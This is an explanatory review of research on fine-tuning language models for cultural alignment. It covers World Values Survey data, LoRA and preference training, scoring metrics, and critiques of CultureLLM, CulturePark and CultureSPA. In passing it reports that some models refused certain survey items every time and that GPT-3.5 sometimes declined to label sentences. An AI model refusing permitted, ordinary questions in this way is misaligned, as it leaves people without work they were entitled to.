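# Fine-tuning language models on survey and culture-specific data for cultural alignment

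## What does it mean to align a model with a culture, and how is it scored?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. When asked whether divorce can be justified, such a model will usually answer, and its answer will be closer to the opinions of some populations than to those of others. Researchers use "cultural alignment" to mean how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given culture, on a stated measure. Several groups have tried to improve this match by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of their material comes from the World Values Survey, a survey of beliefs conducted in waves since 1981.

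In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a review of research on language technology, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) define culture broadly to include a society's collective ideas, shared language and social practices. Few experiments measure all of these, and they observe that most work relies on the borders of countries or standard languages instead. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) use a language as a proxy for its dominant culture. They acknowledge that this is a problem for French, which is spoken in both France and Senegal. Their own evidence about Arabic comes from people in Egypt. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) use a looser proxy in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. They wanted to compare a Polish-built model with Polish people, but Poland did not take part in the survey wave they used, so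 they used Slovak responses instead.

### The World Values Survey

Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded the survey, which has since covered more than 120 societies, with a new wave about every five years. Most of the fine-tuning studies use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. According to the World Values Survey description of that dataset, national teams interview adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The teams draw probability samples, in which each person has a known chance of selection. They aim for the equivalent of 1,200 randomly chosen respondents in a country of more than two million people, and of at least 1,500 in large, varied countries such as China or Brazil. Most interviews were face to face, though people in the United States answered online or by telephone. Each team must translate the questionnaire into every language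 that at least 15 percent of the population speaks.

Published totals differ. Czolgowski and Iyasele give 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, while the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science data archive, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. Most of the difference comes from a final update in April 2024 that added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Two papers that both cite Wave 7 may therefore have used slightly different files. A World Values Survey notice (2025) says Wave 8 began in January 2024 and runs to 2026, so the human answers in most of these comparisons are now between four and nine years old.

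The questions come with fixed answers. In Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful, and the respondent picks one. They read out "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do" and offer four replies, from strongly agree to strongly disagree. "How important is God in your life?" has a scale from 1 to 10. A block of 19 items uses a 1 to 10 scale to ask whether certain actions can ever be justified, including dodging a bus fare, divorce, abortion and terrorism. Interviewers record a "don't know" or a refusal but never offer either as a choice.

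To turn individual answers into a country's answer distribution, researchers drop the don't-knows and refusals and calculate the share of the remaining respondents who chose each option. They usually give more weight to respondents who had a smaller chance of being selected, so that the sample resembles the population. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) defines an option's share as the total weight of the respondents who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who gave a real answer.

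For example, the counts below show how Egyptians and Americans answered the item about political leaders. They are unweighted and come from the World Values Survey catalogue entries for Egypt (2023) and the United States (2024). The percentages exclude the 27 Egyptians and 15 Americans who gave no real answer.

| Men make better political leaders | Egypt, 2018 | United States, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
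| Strongly agree | 547 (46.6%) | 91 (3.5%) |
| Agree | 427 (36.4%) | 317 (12.3%) |
| Disagree | 160 (13.6%) | 1,325 (51.3%) |
| Strongly disagree | 39 (3.3%) | 848 (32.9%) |

Most Egyptians agreed with the statement and most Americans disagreed, but about one person in six in each country took the minority view. A model that predicts that every Egyptian agrees and every American disagrees gets both majorities right but is wrong about roughly a sixth of each population.

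### Why anyone wants to change the models

By default, models tend to answer like people in some Western countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the 19 justifiability items to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. It compared the pattern of each model's ratings with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. On a similarity score from −1 to 1, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than to American ones, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. This comparison excluded five of the twenty models because they refused some items, such as abortion, every time. Because the study included only two populations, it cannot show that Americans are the closest match overall.

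Other work uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. As *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each respondent gets two scores computed from ten survey indicators, such as national pride and interpersonal trust, and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" land in the Catholic European zone of the map. Naming a country in the prompt moves them part of the way toward that country's position.

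### Simulating people, changing defaults, judging texts

Papers use the phrase "cultural alignment" for projects that have rather little to do with one another, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Some researchers want to simulate survey respondents. They put a persona in the prompt, a short description of a person by country, age, sex, education and so on, and ask the model to answer as that person would. AlKhamissi and colleagues based their personas on real participants in the survey, 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and compared each simulated answer with the real person's answer. Wedgwood and colleagues mention population surveys and focus groups as uses for simulated respondents. A simulated population is of little use for either unless its members disagree with each other about as much as real people do.

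Changing a model's own default answers is different from having it adopt a persona. The hope is that when a user in Cairo asks for advice, the reply will reflect local values. It is much less clear that this is desirable. A model whose defaults matched Egypt's on the survey item about political leaders would answer most people who asked that men lead better than women. Wedgwood and colleagues decline to treat a closer match as good in itself, which seems right.

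Their experiment also suggests that a model's skill at simulating a population does not necessarily show in its default behavior. They put 101 questions from the survey to GPT-5.4 and measured how far various prompts moved its answers toward those of a given country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model that its user came from the country moved its answers by 0.007. Asking it to play a person from there moved them by 0.031, and asking it to predict what such a person would say moved them by 0.073. All three shifts are small, but the model was better at predicting a population's views than at adapting to a user from it.

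In other tasks, the right output depends on who is judging. Liu and colleagues give hate speech, politeness and irony as examples, and cite a dataset in which people who share a language but not a culture disagree about what counts as hateful. CultureLLM, a system trained on survey answers, was tested on detecting offensive language, among other tasks. Labeling posts for a content filter doesn't require an opinion about God, so a model could get better at filtering without its survey answers changing. It could also match the survey and still filter poorly.

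### How fine-tuning changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Fine-tuning runs examples through the model and adjusts those numbers a little at a time to make the desired output more probable. Adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory because the training program stores several extra numbers for every parameter it changes.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that burden. It leaves each original matrix W frozen and adds a correction BA, so the model uses W + BA. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. B might then have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, but training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4 percent of the almost 16.8 million in W. B usually starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves as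 it did before. In this example, BA can express only changes of rank 8 or lower.

The pair of small matrices is called an adapter. It can be stored in its own file, so one base model can have a separate adapter for every country. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed fewer than 1,200 training examples and less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor to fine-tune Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. A university department can provide that much data and computing time, which partly explains why there are so many studies of models this size.

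LoRA determines which weights change during training, and the training objective determines how they change. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target. The same method and survey can produce very different models depending on which answers are used as targets. If a training set holds every Egyptian respondent's answer to the item about political leaders, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each option a probability equal to its share of the answers, such as 46.6 percent for "strongly agree". If the researchers keep only the most common answer, the loss is lowest when the model always answers "strongly agree".

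Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model to discourage the new model from drifting too far. Unlike an older approach, DPO doesn't first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people like. For cultural work, someone has to decide what goes in each pair. For example, the preferred answer might be one common in Japan and the rejected answer one common in the United States. Each pair records which answer is preferred, but not what share of people would give each one, such as 60 percent and 40 percent.

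Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates a group of answers to each prompt and a scoring rule rates them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If an answer earns a point whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen respondent, the model collects the most points by always giving the most popular answer. A rule that rates the whole group of answers against the population's distribution would not have this effect.

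### Scoring the result

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer equals the answer of the person it is meant to imitate. If that person chose "strongly agree" on an ordered scale, accuracy treats "agree" as just as wrong as "strongly disagree". AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore also give partial credit, calculated as one minus the ratio of the distance between the two answers to the largest distance the scale allows. On the same 30 questions for both countries, a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 26.0 percent exactly right for Egypt and 39.3 percent for the United States. Partial credit nearly doubled the Egyptian score to 48.6 percent and raised the American one to 64.9 percent.

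Accuracy is unlikely to approach 100 percent because people of the same age, sex, class and schooling still disagree. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that such traits account for less than 10 percent of the variation in most subjective tasks.

The Wasserstein distance compares two whole distributions rather than individuals. If each distribution is a set of piles of sand along the answer scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it travels. It is computed by keeping a running total of each distribution's shares from the bottom of the scale, then summing the absolute differences between the two totals at each step. Dividing by the largest possible distance (3 on a four-point scale, 9 on a ten-point one) gives a number from 0, a perfect match, to 1. On the raw counts above, Egypt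 and the United States are 1.40 apart, or 0.47 after division, which is a large distance. The measure needs an ordered scale. For questions without one, Wedgwood and colleagues use total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move, regardless of how far.

Dispersion retention measures only the spread of answers. It is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means the model always gives the same answer.

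Suppose 40 percent of people answer 1 on a four-point question, 30 percent answer 2, 20 percent answer 3 and 10 percent answer 4. Their average answer is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that answers 2 every time also has an average of 2.0, so comparing averages, which is essentially what comparing positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map does, shows no difference. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the people and 0, 1 and 1 for the model. These differ by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.8, or 0.267 after division by 3. Dispersion retention is 0 because the model's answers don't vary.

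The table compares this model with four others. The accuracy columns are calculated as if a model's answers were unrelated to which person it is imitating.

| Model's answers | Average | Accuracy | With partial credit | Wasserstein distance (divided by 3) | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2.0 | 30% | 73% | 0.8 (0.267) | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1.0 | 40% | 67% | 1.0 (0.333) | 0 |
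| Half 1, half 3 | 2.0 | 30% | 63% | 0.4 (0.133) | 1 |
| Human shares in reverse order | 3.0 | 20% | 53% | 1.0 (0.333) | 1 |
| Human shares exactly | 2.0 | 30% | 64% | 0 (0) | 1 |

The model in the last row reproduces the population perfectly, yet it scores lower on plain accuracy than a model that can only answer 1. With partial credit, it scores lower than both of the models that never vary their answer. A team that trains for accuracy and reports it can therefore raise the score while making the model less representative of a country. Dispersion retention has the opposite weakness. It gives full marks to the model that reverses the country's answers, and also to the model whose simulated respondents answer only 1 or 3, never 2 or 4. The Wasserstein distance does best here, but it does not distinguish "always 1" from the reversed population, and those two failures need quite different remedies.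 It also does not measure whether the right people hold the right opinions, so it stays at zero when the perfect model's answers are shuffled among the respondents.

Real models also concentrate their answers like this. Before any fine-tuning, Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik how important God is to American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The men's actual answers ranged across the scale, with 37 percent at the maximum of 10, while 90 percent of Bielik's answers were 5. The distance between the two sets of answers, after division, was 0.365.

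Many evaluations take a single answer from the model for each question, and a single answer can never match a population that disagrees. In the worked example, no fixed answer does better than 0.267. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question and country for each prompt, and even when they asked GPT-5.4 to predict what a person from the country would say, its average distance was 0.270. Some of that distance is error and some is human disagreement, and the average alone does not show how much comes from each.

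## How can fifty survey questions become a training set?

The World Values Survey has fewer than 300 questions, which is very little text for training a language model. One way to get more is to reword questions many times. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 50 of the questions, paired each with a single answer per culture, and had GPT-4 write variants of the questions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result for about six dollars a model. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) call CultureLLM one of the earliest popular frameworks for adapting models to cultural values, and they build their experiments on its data and tests.

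Li and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so the study's scores may not hold for current ones. The method matters more than the scores because later researchers keep copying or disputing it.

### Fifty questions, one answer each

Li and colleagues wanted questions that covered many topics and that a language model could answer clearly. They consulted several experts on culture and some language models, and kept questions on which the experts and the models showed the same confidence. The chosen questions fall under seven headings: social values, migration, security, science and technology, religious values, ethical values, and political participation. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2024) lists 13 categories for the whole survey, so CultureLLM leaves out categories such as happiness, social trust, economic values,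 and corruption.

Many of the fifty questions are not really about values. Seven ask how often robberies, drug sales, street fights and similar events happen in the respondent's neighborhood, so the answers describe local conditions. Nine ask about the conduct of elections, such as whether officials count the votes fairly. Eight more ask about the effects of immigration, where opinion and fact are hard to separate. The three questions under "ethical values" all concern government surveillance, and the fifty omit the survey's entire long block on whether divorce, abortion and other acts can be justified. Cultural values, as most people would understand them, appear mainly in the fifteen or so social items, about half of which concern women's place in work, education and politics.

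Li and colleagues turned each question into a multiple-choice prompt with a statement, numbered replies and an instruction to choose only one. They then needed a correct answer for each culture. They define a culture by its main language and use one or two countries to represent it. Jordan and Iraq represent Arabic, Mexico and Argentina represent Spanish, and the other seven cultures (Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese and Turkish) have one country each. They defend this approach partly on practical grounds, since a researcher can find test sets in Arabic but not separate ones for Morocco and Jordan.

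The correct answer is the average of the respondents' answers. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women do, the label is "disagree" for English and "strongly agree" for Arabic. The American counts given earlier fit the English label. If the four replies are numbered from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"), the American average is 3.14, which is nearest to "disagree". But the average can differ from the most common reply. In Egypt, which was not one of CultureLLM's countries, the average is 1.74, which is nearest to "agree", although the most common reply was "strongly agree". Li and colleagues also give no rule for turning a fraction such as 1.74 into one of the options.

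Merging two countries adds another layer of averaging. Li and colleagues compared the countries' answers by hand before merging them, and they write that a large divergence would be a reason to train separate models in future. That is sensible, but a two-country group can still hide differences among a language's speakers, and the group labelled Arabic gives no weight to anyone outside Jordan and Iraq.

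Each culture contributes fifty labels. The questions are in English and identical for every culture, so the Turkish and German training sets differ only where their labels do. If two cultures had the same label on forty questions, only the other ten and their variants would make their models differ.

### Ten variants of each question

Li and colleagues considered fifty examples too few for fine-tuning, so they used GPT-4 to create more by changing only the wording of the questions and keeping the human answers. They call this semantic data augmentation. They decided against asking GPT-4 to invent new questions and each culture's answers because the output might be repetitive and GPT-4 might get the cultures wrong, which was the problem they had set out to fix.

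Li and colleagues first gave GPT-4 a survey question and asked for several sentences with the same meaning but different structures. They then used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to convert the question and each paraphrase into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as vectors. They kept a paraphrase if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original question's was above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

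Next, the language-processing toolkit NLTK finds the adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs in each surviving paraphrase. Some of these become blanks, which turns the sentence into a template. GPT-4 proposes synonyms that suit the context, and a program fills the blanks with randomly chosen ones. The finished sentences then go through the similarity filter again. With five templates per question and two finished sentences per template, 50 questions yield 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new examples. Each one keeps the original question's answer.

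Li and colleagues use an item about parents to illustrate the process.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Survey item | "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" |
| First paraphrase | "Making my parents dignified has always been one of my primary objectives in life" |
| Second paraphrase | "The goal to bring vanity to my parents has been a central life goal…" |
| Template from the second paraphrase | "The ___ to bring ___ to my parents has been a ___ life ___…" |
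| Finished example | "The goal to bring pride to my parents has been a central life goal…" |
| Another finished example | "The hope to bring vanity to my parents has been a central life goal…" |

The last line is a mistake, because wanting to make your parents proud is different from wanting to make them vain. Yet the example is still paired with Jordan's answer to the original question, and the model trains on it as if it were a fact about Arab opinion. The word "vanity" was already in the second paraphrase, so it passed the filter twice, and Li and colleagues present both sentences as examples of successful augmentation.

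This could happen because both sentences are about parents and a goal in life, so they resemble each other. A single similarity score cannot distinguish a change to an unimportant word from a change to the word that determines the answer.

To check the quality of the variants, Li and colleagues asked 50 people aged 22 to 26, who had studied English or had a lot of exposure to it, to compare 100 pairs of original and generated sentences. They scored the pairs from 1 (unrelated in meaning) to 5 (the same information in different words), and the average was 4.60. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro also rated the pairs, with averages of 4.99 and 4.93, though GPT-4 had generated the variants itself. These scores suggest that most of the variants are fine, but an average can hide a few bad ones. If one pair in a hundred fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.04. A better check would count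 the variants that a survey respondent might answer differently from the original.

The goals of the augmentation are also in tension. The filter discards sentences that stray too far from the original, but Li and colleagues also want variety, which they measure by "diversity gain", the average distance in embedding space between each new example and the nearest existing one. A sentence can score well on that measure by changing the original's meaning. The 500 sentences also contain no new information about Jordan or Turkey, however varied their wording, because the survey answers are unchanged.

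### What the model learns to output

For a given culture, call the fifty pairs of question x and answer y the set D, and call the reworded pairs g(D). Li and colleagues look for the model f* that minimizes the average loss over both sets:

f* = argmin E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) in D and g(D)

Here f(x) is the model's output for question x, and ℓ is the loss. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a single target per question, so it pushes the model toward one fixed answer even if people in the country disagree.

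In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Li and colleagues wrote the objective as a sum of two losses, one for the original question and one for a reworded version. Taken literally, that gives the 50 originals as much weight as the 500 variants combined. The later formula weights every example equally, so the originals get one eleventh of the total weight. The main results are identical in both versions of the paper, so probably only the notation changed.

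They trained nine models this way, one for each culture, plus a joint model on all nine datasets. The joint model's training data contains up to nine different answers to the same question, so a line at the start of the prompt specifies the culture, for example by describing the model as an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well.

### How the models did

Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 existing test sets, not on whether they had become better at predicting answers to the World Values Survey. The sets contain 68,607 short texts, mostly posts and comments from social media and news sites. Li and colleagues call these culture-related tasks in the paper, but use the plainer label "content moderation tasks" on a slide for the conference where they presented it. According to the paper's list, 35 of the 59 sets are about offensive or hateful language, and most of the others are about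 abuse, threats, bias and spam. In a typical test, the model reads a sentence and must reply with one code if it is offensive and another if it is not.

The cultures in the training data only loosely match those in the test sets. The Bengali model was trained on answers from Bangladesh, but two of its six test sets come from a collection of comments in Indian Bengali. One of the Korean test sets consists of English Reddit posts, and it is hard to see how training on Korean opinion would help a model with those. The three Chinese sets cover spam, bias and stance, but not hate speech or offensive language.

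The score is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Precision is the share of posts the model put in the category that actually belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging there that the model found. A model can't score well on macro F1 by ignoring a rare category. If 10 percent of posts are offensive and a model labels every post harmless, its accuracy is 90 percent but its macro F1 is only 0.47.

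On average, the nine culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent and Gemini Pro by 9.5 percent. They did about as well as GPT-4, which was then a much stronger model than the one they started from. The joint model gained a little over 4 percent. These percentages seem to be points on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, Li and colleagues also trained a Greek model that averaged 0.483 on two tests, against 0.427 for GPT-3.5, and they call this a 5.6 percent improvement. They report almost no harm to general reasoning and arithmetic.

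These are large gains for six dollars, but their distribution across languages is odd. Results were best for English, Chinese and Spanish, and there was no obvious improvement for Korean, which Li and colleagues attribute to the base models having seen less of Korean culture. But the project is motivated by the complaint that models already lean toward the English-speaking West. If the training works by supplying missing cultural knowledge, it should have helped least in English.

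The gains were also much smaller on another model. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same fifty answers per culture on Llama-2-70b-chat, an open 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. The average over the nine cultures rose from 0.391 to 0.409, or about 2 points, which is roughly a quarter of the gain on GPT-3.5.

They then varied the training data to see which parts mattered. Training on the 50 original items alone improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, including the Korean ones. Adding GPT-4's paraphrases helped on most tasks, and replacing words with synonyms helped further. This somewhat weakens the case that the survey answers produce the gains, since every version contained the same answers. But the results are also consistent with the answers mattering, if fifty examples are too few for a model to learn from reliably and repeating them in different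 words helps it learn.

Li and colleagues tried adding 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 generated rewordings to the original examples. Scores on most tasks rose up to 500, but at 1,000 they fell on all of them. The team suggests that the model had by then begun to overfit, learning the particular examples too closely. They tried only four sizes, so the best number could lie anywhere between 100 and 1,000. They also seem to have compared these sizes on the evaluation tasks themselves. If so, the headline result is probably a little too high, because it uses the best of four settings chosen on the same tests.

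In another comparison, Li and colleagues translated the training data into each culture's own language and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the translations. The models trained on English did better, even though nearly all the test posts were in other languages. They attributed this to GPT-3.5 being generally better at English, though translation errors might also have contributed. The result was convenient because a team could build a Bengali model without any Bengali text, but it may not hold for a newer model with stronger Bengali.

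### Letting Gemini Pro judge the answers

Sorting posts into categories is a narrow test, so Li and colleagues also tested free-form answers. GPT-4 wrote 65 open-ended questions on the seven topics of the training data. GPT-3.5 and each CultureLLM model answered them, and Gemini Pro picked the answer that better fit the culture in question. The win rate is the number of times Gemini Pro picked CultureLLM's answer minus the number of times it picked GPT-3.5's, all divided by 65. A positive win rate means that Gemini Pro picked CultureLLM's answer more often.

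| Culture | Win rate against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.615 |
| Portuguese | 0.569 |
| English | 0.492 |
| German | 0.462 |
| Bengali | 0.369 |
| Arabic | 0.215 |
| Chinese | 0.215 |
| Spanish | 0.215 |
| Turkish | −0.062 |

CultureLLM won in eight of the nine cultures. The Turkish model came close to a draw, losing by a net four questions out of 65. The cultures that benefited most were different from those in the moderation tests. Korean has the highest win rate here, but it was the one culture with no clear gain in those tests. Chinese and Spanish were among the best in those tests but are near the bottom here.

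I would not put much weight on this table.

Li and colleagues reasonably chose Gemini Pro as the judge because GPT-4 might favor models from its own family. But the judge has to know what fits Turkish or Bengali culture, and the case for CultureLLM depends on the claim that models of this kind don't know it well. No one from the nine cultures rated the answers. The questions also came from the same seven topics as the training data, so only their wording and format were new.

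Style may also have mattered. In the examples that Li and colleagues give, GPT-3.5 writes long replies that consider several perspectives and urge respect for everyone, while CultureLLM takes a clear position. They regard this as a sign of better cultural fit, but it could also come from training on 550 examples that each end in one definite choice. Taking a clear position would also help on the moderation tests, where GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it could not judge a sentence without context.

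### Do attitudes predict behavior?

Li and colleagues appeal to psychology to explain why survey answers about working mothers should help a model recognize an insult. They cite a 1981 chapter by Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna for the idea that people's opinions are consistent with their behavior, and conclude that the survey is an ideal starting point for training. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite the same chapter for the opposite point, that attitudes and behavior often differ.

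The chapter, "Direct experience and attitude-behavior consistency", argues that attitudes people form through their own experience predict their behavior better than attitudes they pick up secondhand. This only partly supports CultureLLM. People know their own families and jobs firsthand, but many will have learned what they think about election officials or the effects of immigration from the news.

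Even a strong link between attitudes and behavior would not be enough to justify CultureLLM's approach. The psychology research concerns one person's attitude toward something and that same person's behavior toward it. CultureLLM uses a large sample's average attitude toward one set of things to predict how a few other people will label something else. The Arabic model, for example, learns from Jordanians' and Iraqis' answers to a questionnaire, and is tested on whether it agrees with the people who labeled a collection of Arabic tweets. Those annotators may disagree with the average opinion and with each other. Two of the German test sets contain the same 469 posts, labeled by two different experts, and the researchers who collected them found that people's judgments of hate speech were not very reliable.

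A person's opinions about women and reactions to a sexist joke plausibly have common causes. Fine-tuning a language model, however, makes certain replies to certain questions more probable, and experiments are needed to find out whether that changes how the model classifies a joke.

Li and colleagues explain how the survey might relate to each of their tasks. The case for hate speech is fairly good, since the survey covers attitudes toward minorities and a society's norms affect what its members find hateful. The case for spam is weak. They suggest that societies that care more about privacy may welcome stricter filters, but the closest of the fifty questions is about whether the government should be allowed to monitor people's e-mail. They give reasons why a connection could exist but don't measure its strength.

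The assumption is easy to test. If Turkish answers are what help on Turkish posts, the Turkish model should do better on those posts than the German or Korean model. Li and colleagues mainly compare each model with GPT-3.5, which can't settle this, because any kind of fine-tuning might have beaten GPT-3.5. Adilazuarda and colleagues later made the comparison across cultures with newer models, and training on the survey alone mostly did not produce the expected pattern.

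## What other culture-specific text can a model be trained on?

A CultureLLM label such as "strongly agree" doesn't include the reason for the opinion or show how a person who holds it would talk to a neighbor or a boss. Several teams have looked for richer training text, but very little of it comes from people. Most of these projects use a language model to write it, because hiring writers in a dozen countries is slow and expensive.

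The projects in which a model writes the training text get any new information about a culture from quite different sources.

### Arguments between Lily and Abdul

Li, Teney and colleagues (2024), three of whom had also built CultureLLM, kept the survey questions in *CulturePark* but had two chatbots discuss them. GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, an American who takes part in every conversation, and a delegate from one of eight cultures, such as Abdul for Arabic or Mehmet for Turkish. As in CultureLLM, a culture here means a language. The chatbots speak English because, according to the team, models play roles best in English.

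Each conversation opens with a question from the World Values Survey or from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Without guidance, GPT-3.5 plays Abdul badly. For example, Arabic respondents strongly agree that children suffer when their mother works for pay, but the simulated Abdul disagreed. Li and colleagues therefore put the real survey answer in the prompt and tell the chatbots to conform to it, so GPT-3.5 supplies reasons for an opinion that comes from people.

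One item, which CultureLLM also used, is about making one's parents proud. Abdul strongly agrees with it and talks about duty and honor. Lily respects this but puts personal fulfillment first, and Abdul responds by appealing to filial piety. The disagreement is deliberate, because two Chinese agents discussing a question mostly repeated each other. Extra prompts also keep the conversation going, such as a question about whether anything else in the delegate's culture is relevant to the problem.

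GPT-4 then extracts the delegate's opinions from the transcript and compares each with the survey answer. It keeps opinions that agree with the answer, rewrites and rechecks those that contradict it, and drops irrelevant ones. To remove near-duplicates, a program groups the remaining opinions by meaning into up to ten clusters and picks one at random from each. The 4,100 survey questions and answers yield 41,000 training examples, ten for each question. One example is "Strongly agree. I equate my parents' happiness and satisfaction to my own success." The models never train on the dialogues, which are used to generate ten different justifications for each survey answer.

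Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make one GPT-3.5 model per culture. As with CultureLLM, they tested the models mainly on content moderation, using 41 test sets containing 48,895 texts. The models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures and came close in the other three. The team adjusted the number of passes through the training data to improve performance, from 2 for Korean and Turkish to 12 for Arabic. If they used the test sets to make these adjustments, the scores are somewhat inflated.

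For four cultures, they also measured what each stage of the process contributed to the average F1 score.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5 as released) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After GPT-4's check | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

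Portuguese hardly gained. In Bengali and Chinese, more than three quarters of the gain was present before GPT-4 checked anything. This isn't very surprising, because the dialogue prompt already contained the survey answer that GPT-4 checks against.

To test whether the conversation was necessary, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly for ten reasons supporting each survey answer and trained models on those lists. This is a good comparison because the survey answers stay the same and only the way of expanding them differs. The dialogue data worked better than either model's lists in all three cultures they tried (Chinese, Korean and Turkish). They used only fifty survey questions for this test, to match CultureLLM.

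Their other two tests use a 24-item questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on six dimensions, including individualism. The CulturePark models' answers were closer to Hofstede's country scores than GPT-4's were. However, the formula for each dimension includes a constant that researchers choose, so the distances depend partly on that choice.

In the last test, 24 people in their early twenties each studied a culture by chatting with a model, then took the Hofstede questionnaire as an exam. Those who had talked to a CulturePark model were an average of 176 points from the right answers, against 216 for those who had talked to GPT-4. They were also happier with the experience, rating it 4.33 out of 5 against 3. There were only two learners per model in each culture. The outline for their chats also covered fear of disagreeing with one's boss, having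 two bosses and breaking company rules, which are all on Hofstede's questionnaire, so the learners could more or less ask the model for the exam answers. This test therefore largely repeats the previous one, with a person passing on the model's answers. None of these tests measured what members of the eight cultures thought of the training data.

### Answers that change when the prompt names a country

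*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents CultureSPA, a method that uses no human answers. It assumes that a model has learned a good deal about many countries but doesn't use that knowledge unless prompted to. The paper treats each country as a culture, and its experiments cover 18 countries.

Xu and colleagues first have the model they will train, mainly Llama 3 8B from 2024, write new survey questions. For each of 13 topics, the model is given five example questions at a time, three from the World Values Survey and two of its own, and writes another. This produced 13,000 questions, of which 12,847 passed a check for faults. The model then answers each question 19 times, once with a prompt that describes it only as a real person with its own values, and 18 times with prompts that give that person a particular cultural background,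 such as Nigerian or Thai. The researchers keep an answer for a country only if it differs from the answer given with no country in the prompt.

One generated question is whether respondents facing a moral dilemma rely mainly on (1) a personal moral compass, (2) religious teachings or (3) their community's values. The answers below are invented to show how the selection works.

| Background in the prompt | Model's answer | Result |
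|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Serves only for comparison |
| German | 1 | Discarded, because the answer is the same |
| Nigerian | 2 | Kept as a Nigerian training example |
| Thai | 3 | Kept as a Thai training example |

The Nigerian example consists of the prompt with the Nigerian background, the question, and the target output "2". No Germans or Thais are consulted, so Germany gets no example from this question even if most Germans would choose 1, and Thailand gets an example even if most Thais would choose 2.

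Across all questions and countries, this step kept 62,127 answers, about 27 percent of the total. The model's answers shifted most often for Asian and African countries and least for the United States. Questions about religion, security, corruption and the economy produced the most shifts.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect 260 of the generated questions, and 88.5 percent passed on all four criteria: the question made sense, the options made sense, the question and options went together, and the question fitted its topic. None of the criteria concerned the answers, so a question could pass even if its answer was a false stereotype about a culture.

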